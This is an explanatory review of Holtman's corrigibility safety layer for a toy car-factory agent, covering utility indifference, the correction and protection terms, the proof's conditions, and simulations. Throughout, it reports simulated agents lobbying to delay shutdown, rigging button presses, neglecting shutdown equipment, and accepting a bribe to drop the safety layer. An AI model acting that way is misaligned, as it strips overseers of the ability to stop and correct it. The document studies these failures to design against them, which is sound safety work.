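v − E(v | signal gets through) + E(u | signal blocked)

plus a constant left over from earlier changes. The agent computes both expectations at the moment of the switch, so a lottery win beforehand alters the compensation along with everything else. This is the idea that Holtman credits to Armstrong.

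An agent built this way maximises only u until the switch and only v afterwards, and it gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. Armstrong also proves that it does not plan around the change. If it can raise u by 5 now or by 6 later, it waits, even when it knows that by then it will be maximising v and won't raise u at all. He admits another drawback. An indifferent agent has no reason to look after its button and might take it apart for raw materials.

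### The 2015 formula and the rigged coin

Soares and colleagues, with Armstrong among them, tried a variation on this method in their three-stage model. U_N is the utility function for normal operation, U_S the one that rewards shutting down, and a the agent's first action. If the programmers press the button, the agent gets U_S plus a correction:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

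The first term compensates the agent for the utility it would have got without a press, so it has no reason to prevent one. The second subtracts what it expects to gain from a press, so it has no reason to cause one. After a press the correction is fixed, so the agent maximizes U_S. Before a press, its expected utility is E[U_N | no press; a] whether a press is coming or not. Soares and colleagues prove that it will therefore not give up even a small amount of utility just to change the probability of a press.

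The problem is that E[U_N | no press] averages only over the futures in which nobody presses the button, and the agent can influence which futures those are. Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss that is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, its expected utility is 5. But it can build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10, and the agent builds the arm.

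The arm removes the bad outcomes from the average without affecting the coin, which Soares and colleagues call managing the news. For the same reason, the agent has a reason to dismantle anything that would press the button after heads. An agent that can't reach its own button might commit to provoking someone into pressing it after every bad outcome.

Armstrong's original version avoids this trick because his condition is a random event independent of everything before it. An agent can infer a great deal about a coin from the fact that nobody pressed the button, but nothing from the fact that a quantum measurement blocked the signal.

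Holtman reproduced the problem in his simulator. In step 3, his agent can build the arm and take a gamble that produces 20 petrol cars if it wins and none if it loses, instead of the usual 10. Building the arm takes no resources, and he switched lobbying off. An agent without any correction needs about a 69% chance of winning to gamble, because losing would also mean an early press and three fewer steps of petrol production. It gambled at 70% and refused at 60%. The agent with the 2015 formula gambled at every probability Holtman tried, down to 30%.

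The simulator also exposed a second fault. To compute the correction, the agent goes back to the moment before the press and calculates the expected utility of a future with no press. But in the factory it knows exactly when the press will come, so that future has a probability of zero. Conditioning on it means dividing zero by zero. Armstrong had warned of this in 2010, which is partly why he recommended a quantum measurement. Holtman's simulator needs some value for the undefined result, and he chose zero. The agent then lobbied for a later press, much as it does with no correction. Holtman adds that no other constant would have made the agent indifferent.

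Holtman also tested a simpler formula that drops both conditions but still goes back one step. This agent behaves well at lobbying powers of 0.2 and 0.5. At 1 and above, it lobbies for an *earlier* press, and at 5 it does so in the first step. Going back one step means that the agent scores its last action before the press again, once with each reward function. If it built nine petrol cars while lobbying, they are worth 18 under R_N and −18 under R_S. The correction subtracts the second score from the first, so the agent collects an unearned bonus of 36 at the press. Discounting makes the bonus worth more the sooner it arrives, so an agent with enough lobbying power gives up a few petrol cars to get it earlier.

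### Holtman's correction

Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might cure the news management, and left the details to later work. In place of the average over futures in which nobody happens to press the button, the agent would work out what would follow if a press made no difference. Holtman's correction does roughly this. His agent's full reward function R has three cases:

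- before the press, R'_N, which is R_N + g
- in the first step after the press, R_S + f
- in every later step, R_S

The term g is for protecting equipment, and it can be zero for the moment. Holtman's choice for f is

f_c(rx) = V(R'_N, R'_N x) − V(R_S, R_S x)

Here V(R'_N, R'_N x) is the value, measured by R'_N, of a future that starts in the present state x, where the agent acts on R'_N and ignores the button. V(R_S, R_S x) is the value, measured by R_S, of a future where the agent acts on R_S.

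When the button is pressed, the agent expects V(R_S, R_S x) from following R_S. The correction subtracts exactly this amount and adds V(R'_N, R'_N x). The agent therefore expects a total of V(R'_N, R'_N x), the same as if it could carry on making petrol cars.

Suppose the factory never closes. Making petrol cars for ever is worth 20 / (1 − 0.9) = 200, and making electric cars for ever is worth 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100. The correction is 200 − 100 = 100, so when the button is pressed, the agent gets 100 from electric cars and 100 from the correction, or 200 in all. The next table gives the value of the whole future, measured at the start, if the agent doesn't lobby.

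| People press the button | Total without the correction | Total with f_c |
|---|---|---|
| After step 1 | 110.0 | 200 |
| After step 6 | 146.9 | 200 |
| After step 12 | 171.8 | 200 |
| Never | 200.0 | 200 |

The correction removes the agent's gain from delaying the press of the stop button, but each act of lobbying still means making one fewer petrol car. An agent that lobbied in each of the first six steps would lose 2 units of utility per step, about 9.4 in total after discounting, and gain nothing.

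In the factory that closes after 25 steps, the correction shrinks as the end approaches because there is less petrol production left to make up for. It is about 86 if the button is pressed after step 6 and about 41 if it is pressed after step 20, so no fixed bonus could match both. Holtman ran this agent with lobbying powers of 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. Each time, it made petrol cars for six steps, until the button was pressed, and electric cars from then on, without lobbying in either direction.

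Neither term in f_c contains a condition, so there is no division by zero. Both terms also start from the state after the press rather than the one before, which removes the bonus of 36. The agent also no longer gains from the rigged coin. If the coin lands tails and the arm presses the button, the agent has already lost in the resulting state x, and carrying on from there is worth 0. Building the arm therefore has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching.

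The agent's calculations include an exact prediction of when someone will press its stop button, and in some unusual cases this prediction affects what it does. Holtman therefore warns that it isn't quite accurate to describe the agent as believing that nobody will ever press the button. Most of the time, though, it plans as if the press didn't matter. In one run, it spent step 6 improving the factory so that it could build 20 petrol cars per step, although the press came at the end of that step and it never used the improvement.

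### What indifference leaves out

"The same as watching" also means that the agent has no objection to the arm. In the simulated gamble, Holtman's agent refused when the odds of getting more cars were 30% or 40%, had no preference at 50%, and gambled at 60% and 70%. Its choice depended only on those odds. Because the gamble came with the arm, a loss still pressed the button, which violates the requirement that the agent not cause a press.

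In another set of runs, the agent can press the button or disable it in step 3, and either action changes car production in that step. If the actions lower production by 1%, the agent does neither. If production stays the same, it has no preference between pressing the button, disabling it and doing neither. If production rises by 1%, it presses the button or disables it, with no preference between the two.

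The correction cancels the value of the press itself, but R_N can still give the agent a reason to touch the button. Holtman proposes building the agent and its button so that pressing or disabling the button uses up substantial resources, which the agent would rather spend on making cars. In one of his designs, a control centre keeps sending the agent signed messages that allow it to continue using R_N, and the agent treats a stop in the messages as a button press. To disable this button, the agent would have to crack the encryption or steal the centre's key. This is sensible engineering, but it makes two of the five requirements depend partly on hardware and not just on f_c.

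Indifference also leads the agent to neglect equipment that it will need after the button is pressed. Holtman added a process to the toy world that, at step 10, will destroy the factory's ability to make electric cars. The agent can stop this process in step 3, but it then makes one fewer petrol car. The agent with no safety layer stops the process because it expects to need electric cars later, and it also lobbies. The agent with f_c doesn't stop the process. It makes petrol cars for six steps and electric cars for three, and then stands idle until the factory closes.

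With the electric line intact, the 19 steps after the press are worth about 86 by R_S, and the correction adds about another 86, for a total of 173. If the line is going to fail, those steps are worth only about 27, but the correction rises to about 146, so the total is still 173. Because the correction fully offsets the lost value, the agent wouldn't give up even one car to save the line. Soares and colleagues had found this effect in their own formula, under which an agent would spend nothing on making its construction machinery obey a stop signal.

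Their five requirements don't mention equipment, so Holtman adds a sixth. The agent must have an incentive to maintain the sensors and *actuators*, the devices through which it acts on the world, that it needs for its shutdown behaviour to be at least minimally successful. The term g serves this requirement:

g_c(rx, sy) = −10,000 if V(R_S, R_S x) < τ, and 0 otherwise

The threshold τ is 5 in all of Holtman's simulations. Before anyone presses the stop button, the agent loses 10,000 in any step where an agent that switched to R_S could no longer earn at least 5 under R_S. A working electric line earns 10 in a single step, so the penalty doesn't apply while the line can still run.

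With g_c added, the agent pays for the rescue in step 3, doesn't lobby, and makes electric cars until the factory closes. The penalty affects the agent's choices through the correction f_c, whose first term is the value of carrying on under R'_N, which includes g_c. If the agent let the line fail, the penalty would apply in every step of that imagined future from step 10 onwards, which would reduce the agent's compensation at the press by tens of thousands of units. The penalty never applies before the press in this example, because people press the button after step 6 and the line wouldn't fail until step 10.

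The protection depends on how well the two constants are chosen. In a factory that never closes, a line that produced only one electric car per step would be worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, which is above the threshold, so the agent could let nine-tenths of its electric capacity decay without a penalty. A higher τ would protect more, but designers would have to know beforehand how much R_S reward is realistic. The objection that Soares and colleagues raised to penalties is weaker against g_c than against a ban on "deception", because g_c depends on what the agent could still achieve rather than on a list of forbidden acts. But if R_S left out something that matters for a safe shutdown, g_c would not protect it.

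### Does the protection term bring back the incentive?

In an online discussion of Holtman's paper, one commenter argued from a quick reading that g_c undoes the effect of f_c. The commenter took g_c to be an extra reward for staying shut down after people press the button. If Holtman raised that reward and left the correction unchanged, the correction would subtract too little. The agent would then gain from a press, and with enough lobbying power it would try to get people to press the button sooner.

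The paper's design avoids this fault, which would be serious and which designs of this kind can easily have. Holtman puts g_c in R'_N, which applies before the button is pressed, and leaves R_S unchanged. He also computes the first term of f_c from R'_N rather than R_N, so the correction already includes whatever g_c adds or subtracts.

The clearest test is a factory that never closes and has permanently lost its electric line. The agent then earns 20 − 10,000 = −9,980 in every step before the press, and continuing is worth −99,800. If f_c used R_N, its first term would be 200, so a press would raise the agent's value from −99,800 to 200 and give it a strong incentive to get its button pressed. With R'_N in the formula, the first term is also −99,800. The agent does equally badly with or without a press, so it gains nothing by trying to cause one.

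Holtman replied on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety, that adding g_c creates no incentive to press the button. If it did, he wrote, the incentive would appear in the simulation with the failing electric line, and his proof would not have been possible. The simulation is the weaker argument because it covers only one situation at a lobbying power of 0.6, and the commenter expected the problem at higher powers. The proof shows that the agent acts exactly like an R'_N agent until the button is pressed, whatever its lobbying power, as long as the proof's conditions hold.

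## The proof, and the condition each step uses

The proof compares three agents that differ only in their reward function. The first has the full function R, including the correction term f_c and the protection term g_c. The second has only R'_N, so it ignores the button and makes petrol cars for as long as the factory runs. The third has only R_S and makes electric cars from the start. Holtman proves that, under three conditions, the R agent takes the same action as the R'_N agent before people press the button, and the same action as the R_S agent afterwards.

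### Harmless drift and the tie-breaking rule

This comparison works only while the R agent still has R. As the simulation of changes to R_N showed, the agent has no reason to avoid a change that leaves its choices equally good under R. Holtman calls a new reward function *materially different* if it makes the successor agent take actions that no longer maximise the value of the original function.

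He ran the same kind of test on R_S. In step 3 the agent could raise the reward for a petrol car after the press from −2 to a higher number, while still building its usual ten cars. The agent was indifferent to the change when the new reward was 0.5, and never made it when the new reward was 1, 1.5 or 2. An electric car earns 1 after the press, so a successor that got 0.5 for a petrol car would still build electric ones. At 1, the successor would have no preference and might build petrol cars, each of which is worth −2 to the present agent.

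Such drift is harmless only if the agent predicts its future correctly. Suppose an agent has raised the reward for an electric car in R_N to 1.5, and the factory then unexpectedly gets a line that can build 14 electric cars per step. The altered agent would use the line because 14 × 1.5 = 21 is more than the 20 it gets for petrol cars, even though the electric cars are worth only 14 under the original function.

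Drift also makes an exact proof awkward. After a change or two, the agent would have some other function that happens to lead to the same choices as R, and every later step would have to deal with all the functions of that sort. Holtman's tie-breaking rule avoids this. To state it exactly, he defines dntu(x), the set of actions that "do not touch the utility" when the world outside the reward function is in state x:

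a ∈ dntu(x) if, for every reward function r and every next state sy, p(rx, a, sy) > 0 implies s = r

An action belongs to dntu(x) when every next state that has any chance of following it contains the same reward function as before. If some other process might overwrite the function during the step, the action must be certain to stop that process. In some world states no action can do this, so dntu(x) is empty.

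The agent in the proof, πₚ, first finds the actions with the highest expected utility. If any of them are in dntu(x), it chooses among those. If several remain, it follows a fixed rule, such as taking the shortest command sequence and breaking any further tie by alphanumerical order. The proof requires two agents that rank all their actions identically to pick the same action, and without a fixed rule they could break a tie differently.

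The tie-breaking rule makes the successor's function identical to R, not just equivalent to it, so that one formula can replace another later in the proof. The agent's safety doesn't depend on the rule, at least in the setting Everitt and colleagues studied, where their theorem holds however the agent breaks ties.

### The three conditions

The first condition concerns the preservation of the reward function:

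**C1:** πₚ(rx) ∈ dntu(x), for every x and for r = R, R'_N and R_S

C1 requires that, in every world state, each of the three agents chooses an action that leaves its reward function unchanged. The tie-breaking rule can't guarantee this, because it helps only if one of the best actions is in dntu(x). C1 fails if something overwrites the function whatever the agent does, or if the agent gains more by changing the function than by keeping it. The condition has to cover the R'_N and R_S agents too, because the correction term and the theorem both refer to what those agents would do.

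C1 is an assumption about both the environment and what the agent will decide there, which makes it hard to check. Hibbard, and Everitt and colleagues, derived something close to it, but only for worlds where nothing outside the agent can change it. Holtman assumes C1 outright, so the proof also covers worlds that contain threats to the reward function, provided the agent can block them and blocking them is its best action.

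Requiring C1 to hold "in every world state" is stronger than the proof needs. The proof of what the agent does in a given state requires C1 only in that state and in the states that could follow, including those the agent merely considers in its calculations.

The second condition applies to the reward functions:

**C2:** R_X(r₁x, r₁y) = R_X(r₂x, r₂y), for all x and y, where R_X, r₁ and r₂ can each be R, R'_N or R_S

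C2 requires that the score for a step not depend on which of the three functions the agent has during that step. R_N and R_S satisfy C2 because they count each car the same, whichever function the agent had when it built the car. The correction term also satisfies it, since f_c depends only on x. A function that added 1 to the score for every step in which the agent had R installed would violate C2. C2 does allow a function that penalizes the agent for changing its reward function, because it compares only steps in which the function stays the same.

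C2 is the easiest condition to meet, since designers write the reward functions themselves. Holtman notes that all the functions in his paper satisfy it.

The third condition concerns the physics of the world:

**C3:** p(rx, a, ry) has the same value for r = R, R'_N and R_S, whatever x, y and the action a are

Under C3, the rest of the world can respond to what the agent does, but not to which of the three functions it has stored. People can react to the agent's lobbying, for example, but if two agents send the same letters and build the same cars, each outcome must be equally likely for both, even if one has stored R and the other R_S. A device that read the agent's memory and acted on the contents would violate C3, and the agent may have a reason to build one.

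Perfect blindness of this kind is physically difficult, because the three functions are different patterns in the agent's computer and so affect their surroundings slightly differently. Holtman argues that engineers could come close enough that the difference would not matter in practice.

Other proofs about self-modifying agents rest on similar assumptions. C2 and C3 correspond roughly to the modification independence that Everitt and colleagues require, and C3 has much the same effect as Hibbard's ban on reading the agent's program. More recently, Hudson defines a "basic" goal as one that places no value on which goal the agent has before or after a step. Hudson's Condition 1 requires that two agents taking the same action cause the same outcomes, even if their goals differ. Hudson uses this condition to show that a corrigible agent performs as well as the original, but does not need it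 to show that the agent is corrigible.

An earlier method by Orseau and Armstrong works only if the world states leave out the agent and the shutdown signals. Hudson also writes that the older design, which uses f_c, has a similar problem. Taken literally, Hudson's comparison is wrong, because Holtman's world states contain both the reward function and the button. But C3 brings back part of the restriction by requiring that nothing outside the agent respond to the difference between R, R'_N and R_S.

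### From the conditions to the theorem

The theorem consists of equations between actions:

Before the press: πₚ(Rx) = πₚ(R'_N x)

After the press: πₚ(Rx) = πₚ(R_S x)

If someone secretly replaced R with R'_N at any time before the press, the agent would send exactly the same commands in its next step. This is stronger than a claim that agents with R and R'_N act alike on average or with high probability.

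The proof works backwards, starting with the period after the press. The table lists the steps in order, with the conditions each one uses.

| Step | Result | Uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Branches in which the reward function changes drop out of the formulas | C1 |
| 2 | Once the press is at least one step in the past, the agent acts as an R_S agent and its future has the same value | Step 1, C2, C3 |
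| 3 | In the first step after the press, the agent acts as an R_S agent | Steps 1 and 2, C2, C3 |
| 4 | At that same moment, its future has the value that an R'_N agent would give its own future | Steps 1 to 3, C2, C3, the form of f_c |
| 5 | Before the press, the agent acts as an R'_N agent | Steps 1 and 4, C2, C3 |

**Step 1.** The original value function adds up all possible next states sy, including those in which the agent has a new reward function s. By C1, the agent's chosen action never leads to such a state, so these terms have probability zero. That leaves

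V(r_c, rx) = Σ_y p(rx, πₚ(rx), ry) · [ r_c(rx, ry) + γV(r_c, ry) ]

where V is the value function for agents with the tie-breaking rule.

Holtman makes the same cut in the formula used to pick the agent's action, but the argument has a small gap there because the formula also evaluates actions that the agent rejects, and C1 does not apply to those. Suppose the agent's best action leaves its reward function alone and is worth 10. Another action has a 50% chance of leaving the function alone, with an outcome worth 30, and a 50% chance of scrambling it, with an outcome worth −100. This action is worth 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 100 = −35, so the agent rejects it. But if the scrambled branch is left out, the action appears to be worth 15, and the agent chooses it. Such large negative values are possible in the factory, since g_c alone can subtract 10,000 in a step.

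Restricting the shortened formula to actions in dntu(x) closes the gap. C1 guarantees that the agent's real choice is in that set. That choice is the best of all actions, so it is also the best in the set. The set is the same for all three agents, so the rest of the proof holds unchanged.

**Step 2.** Suppose people pressed the button at least one step ago. The formula for the agent's choice contains V, which contains V for the next step, and so on. Holtman expands this into a single formula, which may be infinite. It contains only discount factors, probabilities of the form p(Rx, a, Ry), rewards of the form R(Rx, Ry), and operations that add terms or pick the best one.

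The proof uses C3 to replace each probability with p(R_S x, a, R_S y). Each world state includes a record of its past, so an earlier press remains in the record of every later state, and R is therefore the same as R_S throughout. The proof then uses C2 to replace R_S(Rx, Ry) with R_S(R_S x, R_S y). The result is identical to the formula for the R_S agent. Both agents break ties in the same way, so they take the same action. The same replacements show that V(R, Rx) = V(R_S, R_S x).

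The values in these formulas have to be finite. The paper allows a discount factor of 1, but in a factory that never closes, both terms of f_c would then be infinite and their difference would be undefined. For an endless future, the proof therefore also needs bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1, such as the 0.9 in the simulations.

**Step 3.** In the first step after the press, the agent's reward is R_S + f_c. The correction depends on the state the agent is already in and not on what it does next, so it adds the same amount to the value of every action. In the factory that never closes, f_c is 100. If the agent makes electric cars from the following step onwards, its options are worth:

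| Action in the first step after the press | Value without f_c | Value with f_c |
|---|---|---|
| Build 10 electric cars | 100 | 200 |
| Do nothing | 90 | 190 |
| Build 9 petrol cars and lobby | 72 | 172 |
| Build 10 petrol cars | 70 | 170 |

The order is the same in both columns, so Holtman can drop f_c from the formula for the agent's choice and use C2 and C3 as before to turn it into the formula for the R_S agent.

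This would work for any correction that depends only on x, including zero. That is why even the uncorrected agent in the simulations switched to electric cars immediately after the press.

**Step 4.** The exact form of f_c matters when the agent values the press in advance. By step 3, the agent acts as an R_S agent after the press, so it earns V(R_S, R_S x) from its actions and receives f_c on top:

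V(R, Rx) = V(R_S, R_S x) + [ V(R'_N, R'_N x) − V(R_S, R_S x) ] = V(R'_N, R'_N x)

The terms cancel only because the agent acts as an R_S agent. If it received less than V(R_S, R_S x) after the press, the correction would not make up the difference.

**Step 5.** For a state before the press, Holtman writes out the agent's formula again but stops each branch where a press occurs. Up to that point R is the same as R'_N, so he can use C3 to replace the probabilities and C2 to replace the rewards. Each branch that reaches a press ends in a term V(R, Rx), which by step 4 equals V(R'_N, R'_N x). These replacements turn the formula into the R'_N agent's formula.

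At the last step before the press is due in the factory that never closes, building ten petrol cars is worth 20 + 0.9 × 200 = 200. Lobbying for a delay is worth 18 + 0.9 × 200 = 198, whether or not it works, because the next state is worth 200 with or without a press. An R'_N agent calculates the same two values. The result therefore holds however good the agent is at lobbying.

### Why the agent also protects its shutdown reward

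The theorem relies on C1 for the preservation of R. Holtman separately proves that the agent has an incentive to protect the R_S part of R. This is surprising at first, because the agent with f_c let its electric line fail when saving it would have meant giving up one car. One online commenter expected the agent to neglect its shutdown behaviour too, reasoning that the design was essentially the one Soares and colleagues had already examined.

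The proof compares two actions. One builds ten petrol cars, and the other builds the same cars but also changes R_S into a materially different function, R_Δ. If the agent takes the second action, its future at the moment of the press is worth, by the original R,

V(R_S, R_Δ x) + V(R'_N, R'_N x) − V(R_S, R_S x)

V(R_S, R_Δ x) is the score the original R_S gives the altered agent's behaviour, and V(R_S, R_S x) is the score it would have given an unaltered agent's. If R_S doesn't change, the terms cancel. If it does, the altered agent scores lower, but the correction still subtracts the unaltered agent's full score. A broken electric line, however, lowers both terms equally, so the agent loses nothing.

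Suppose that in step 3 the agent in the endless factory could change the reward for a petrol car in R_S from −2 to 2. After the press, its successor would build ten petrol cars per step. Under the original R_S, these are worth −20 per step, or −20 / (1 − 0.9) = −200 in total. At the press, the future would be worth −200 + 200 − 100 = −100, compared with 200 if R_S stayed the same. If the press comes after step 6, this loss of 300 is about 197 when discounted to step 3. The agent gets nothing in return for the loss, so it doesn't change R_S.

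The proof needs a non-zero probability that someone will press the button. Otherwise the loss occurs in no branch and the agent is indifferent. The incentive to protect R_S shrinks as this probability falls. If the press after step 6 had a 1% chance of happening and no other press were possible, the expected loss would be about 2, roughly the reward for one petrol car. An agent that considers a press very unlikely therefore has little reason to spend resources on protecting R_S.

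Holtman also assumes that the altered successor is itself corrigible, acting as an R'_N agent before the press and as an R_Δ agent afterwards. This keeps the successor from shifting the press, so the two futures can be compared branch by branch. He extends C3 to the altered function. The proof therefore covers changes to R_S that leave the rest of the safety layer working, but not changes that remove the correction term. For that case he relies on such agents' general incentive to preserve their reward functions.

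This limit matters for an exchange under *New paper*, the post that announced the work on the forum LessWrong in 2019. A commenter worried that a trained model might learn how to disable a corrigibility layer that its designers had added separately. Holtman replied that the agent might know how to disable the layer, but that the layer gives it an incentive not to, unless an attack on the agent succeeds. The proof supports this reply only for R_S, and for the layer as a whole the reply depends on the more general argument about agents and their goals.

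### How far the proof covers the six requirements

Holtman concludes that under C1, C2 and C3 his agent meets the five requirements of Soares and colleagues and a sixth that he added. The equations establish only the first, that the agent follows R_S after the press, and the fifth, that it pursues its normal goal before the press. Strictly, that normal goal is R'_N, so the agent acts like one with the baseline R_N only where the protection term g_c does not change its choices.

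The theorem reduces the second and third requirements, which concern preventing and causing the button press, to whether an R'_N agent would interfere with the button. It would if interfering had a useful side effect, as in the runs where interference raised car production by 1%. Holtman therefore has to assume that R_N contains no incentive concerning the button, and he relies on physical design to make interference take a lot of resources. The abstract of a follow-up paper, *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020), claims more cautiously that a related safety layer suppresses the incentive to manipulate people "partially, and sometimes fully".

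The fourth requirement covers sub-agents and successors. The proof about R_S partly supports it for successors, while the evidence for sub-agents comes from a simulation in which the agent can build a second petrol line run by a sub-agent. The agent can choose a sub-agent that obeys a stop signal or one that ignores it, at the same cost. It has no preference between them with f_c alone, but builds only the stoppable type when g_c is added. Under R_S, an unstoppable line would lose 20 per step while the electric line earned 10, so the future after a press would fall below the threshold of 5 and the penalty of 10,000 would apply.

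This protection depends on the size of the second line. In a factory that never closes, an unstoppable line that built four petrol cars per step would lose only 8 of the 10 that the electric line earned, leaving 2 per step. The future under R_S would still be worth 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20, so no penalty would apply and the agent would again be indifferent. Holtman also tried multiplying f_c by 0.9, so that the agent gave some weight to what would happen after the press. This change gave the agent a reason of its own to avoid the unstoppable line, but the agent also lobbied twice for a later press.

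Sub-agents that work on smaller tasks are harder to cover. A line that makes petrol engines builds no petrol cars, so R_S doesn't penalise it, and an agent of any of the simulated designs would have no reason to make it stoppable. Holtman expects advanced agents to prefer machines that they can stop and redirect, because they will rarely be sure which tasks they will need done later. This is plausible, but the uncertainty would have to come from sources such as changes in demand or supplies, because the agent plans as if a button press didn't matter. He also suggests that society could make components with built-in stop functions cheaper than those without.

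| Requirement | Support for it |
|---|---|
| 1. Shut down after the press | Proved as an equation of actions, under C1 to C3 |
| 2. No incentive to prevent the press | The theorem reduces this to how an R'_N agent would act; the rest depends on physical design and on R_N containing no incentive concerning the button |
| 3. No incentive to cause the press | The same as for requirement 2 |
| 4. Sub-agents and successors also obey | Sub-agents: simulation and informal argument. Successors: the general incentive to preserve R, with a proof for R_S if a press is possible and the altered successor is corrigible |
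| 5. Otherwise pursue the normal goal | Proved as an equation of actions for R'_N, under C1 to C3 |
| 6. Maintain the equipment needed after the press | Simulation with g_c, and a suitable choice of threshold and penalty |

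## What makes an environment non-hostile

The corrigibility proof covers environments that Holtman calls "non-hostile", meaning that they satisfy C1, the condition that the agent's chosen action always leaves its reward function unchanged. Holtman writes that some version of C1 seems unavoidable. Whether C1 holds depends partly on how robustly people build the agent and partly on the society around it, so "non-hostile" describes both the agent and its surroundings. For example, a workshop where visitors sometimes pull out cables is hostile to a robot that keeps its memory in an open rack, but not to one that keeps it in a safe.

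C1 does not cover every kind of hostility. If an unstoppable process destroyed the factory's electric line, the agent's reward function would survive and C1 could still hold. But the agent could not meet the sixth requirement, to maintain the equipment it needs after the button press. Holtman therefore assumes separately that the agent can do this in its environment.

### Does C1 assume what the proof sets out to show?

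C1 is not enough to make an agent corrigible, so the proof is not circular in assuming it. C1 assumes that the agent keeps its safety layer, which a corrigible agent has to do, but an agent can keep its reward function and still behave badly. In the original car factory, no action can alter a reward function, so even the agent without a correction term satisfies C1, and it still lobbies. The proof shows that f_c removes the reason to lobby from an agent that keeps its function.

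The charge of circularity is fairer for successor agents. The fourth requirement is that successors also obey the stop button, and this follows directly from C1, which assumes that every successor has the original function R, including its response to the button. The only independent support for the result is the agent's incentive to preserve R.

C1 requires the agent to succeed in preserving its utility function every time, and an incentive to preserve it does not guarantee this. Other considerations in the agent's calculation may outweigh the incentive, or the agent may try to protect the function and fail.

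The condition also applies equally to attackers and well-meaning engineers, because in Holtman's model people are part of the same physical process as everything else. If a technician opens the casing and edits R by hand without pressing the button, C1 holds only if the agent stops her. People can therefore correct this agent only through the channel R already provides for.

Holtman's follow-up paper widens that channel. Its agent has a fixed outer function, the *container reward function*, which uses whatever *payload reward function* people last uploaded at an input terminal. The agent's incentive is to protect the container, so people can replace the payload as often as they like. The agent would still have reason to resist someone who tried to rewrite the container.

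### The Unstoppable Weasel

Holtman illustrates hostile environments with two animals. The *Unstoppable Weasel* enters the agent's computer and chews the wiring, which scrambles the reward function. No action can keep it out, so dntu(x), the set of actions that are certain to leave the reward function unchanged, is empty, and no agent can be corrigible in this environment.

A weasel may also get in when the agent could stop it but doing so would take too many resources. Suppose an agent with the reward function R'_N, in the factory that never closes, can guard against the weasel by building one fewer petrol car in every step. A scrambled agent builds nothing. With the guard, the future is worth 18 / (1 − 0.9) = 180. Without it, the future is worth about 169 if the weasel has a 2% chance of getting in at each step, so the agent keeps the guard. If the chance is only 1%, the future without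 the guard is worth about 183, so the agent goes without it. C1 then fails even though the agent could have protected its function and had an incentive to do so.

### The Bribal Cat

The second animal, the *Bribal Cat*, appears just before step 3 and offers the agent some new petrol cars if it replaces the correction f_c with zero. The agent can refuse and keep its function, so dntu(x) is not empty, and C1 fails only if accepting is worth more than refusing.

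In Holtman's simulation, with a lobbying power of 0.6, the agent refuses bribes of 0, 2 and 4 cars. It accepts 6 cars and every larger bribe he tried. The successor has no correction term, so it lobbies in each of the next seven steps, and people press the button after step 11 instead of step 6.

The price follows from how the agent scores that future. It uses its original function, which still includes f_c, so the later press is neither a gain nor a loss. What it does lose is one petrol car in each of the seven steps its successor spends lobbying. Discounted to step 3, this comes to

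2 × (0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁷) ≈ 9.4

Four cars are worth 8, which is too little to make up for the loss, and six are worth 12.

The number of cars the agent would accept in exchange for its safety layer therefore doesn't depend on the harm to people. The exchange takes away people's ability to stop petrol production on time, but the agent counts only the cars that its successor will fail to build. An agent with more lobbying power would accept fewer cars. At a lobbying power of 8, the successor needs to lobby only twice to keep the button unpressed until the run ends, and by the same arithmetic the agent would accept about one car.

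The Cat's offer resembles Omohundro's game-theoretic exception, in which an agent gains by changing its goals and letting its rivals see the change. Here the agent gains because the Cat rewards it for the change. The Cat cannot exist in the model that Everitt and colleagues used, because the agent's observations in that model never depend on how it has modified itself. Their theorem about realistic agents therefore doesn't contradict Holtman's simulation.

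### What the agent does before the offer

The agent can foresee the Cat's visit from the start, and sometimes it prepares. Holtman fixed the bribe at 6 cars and varied the lobbying power, in runs of 15 steps:

| Lobbying power | Steps 1 and 2 | Takes the bribe in step 3? | When people press the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Builds petrol cars | Yes | After step 11 |
| 1.0 | Builds petrol cars | Yes | After step 15 |
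| 1.5 | Lobbies twice for an earlier press | Yes | After step 3 |
| 2.0 | Lobbies twice for an earlier press | No | After step 2 |
| 2.5 | Builds petrol cars | Yes | Not during the run |
| 3.0 | Lobbies once for an earlier press | Yes | After step 3 |
| 4.0 | Lobbies once for an earlier press | No | After step 2 |
| 8.0 | Builds petrol cars | Yes | Not during the run |

At a power of 1.5, two acts of lobbying bring the button press forward from step 6 to step 3. The agent takes the bribe in step 3, and people press the button before the successor can lobby. The agent gives up two petrol cars so that its successor won't waste more. Holtman describes this as placing the successor where its actions will score best by the original function.

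At powers of 2 and 4, the press comes before the Cat's offer, and the agent never takes the bribe. It still gives up cars to lobby because the correction term, f_c, gives it the value of the bribe anyway. When people press the button, f_c compensates the agent for what an R'_N agent would have earned from that point on, including the cars that agent would have accepted from the Cat.

The pattern jumps back and forth because the agent is comparing two small losses. At a power of 2, the agent lobbies twice beforehand because this loses 3.8, discounted to step 1, while leaving the lobbying to its successor would lose about 4.05. At 2.5, the successor needs to lobby fewer times, which loses only about 3.2, so the agent does not lobby beforehand.

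In steps 1 and 2 of these runs, the agent still has its whole safety layer and no one has tampered with anything, but it manipulates people because it expects to change its function later. A designer therefore has to test whether C1 will also hold in the future, because an expected failure can make the agent misbehave now.

### A penalty on changing the function

An obvious defence is to make the change itself expensive. Holtman tried an agent that loses 10,000 in any step where its reward function changes:

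new reward = R(rx, sy) − 10,000 if r ≠ s, and R(rx, sy) otherwise

The bribe then has to cover both the penalty and the lobbying, which total about 10,009.4, or roughly 5,005 petrol cars. In the simulation, the agent refuses 5,004 cars and accepts 5,006. The penalty makes the necessary bribe a thousand times larger, but it doesn't make the agent refuse every bribe.

Everitt and colleagues considered punishing self-modification but decided against it. In their model, a realistic agent already avoids harmful changes, and a punishment would also discourage useful ones, such as a rewrite that makes the same decisions faster. Holtman's penalty has a similar drawback. Changing the reward for an electric car in R_N from 1 to 1.5 would not affect what the agent builds, but the agent would lose as much reward as if it had dropped the entire safety layer.

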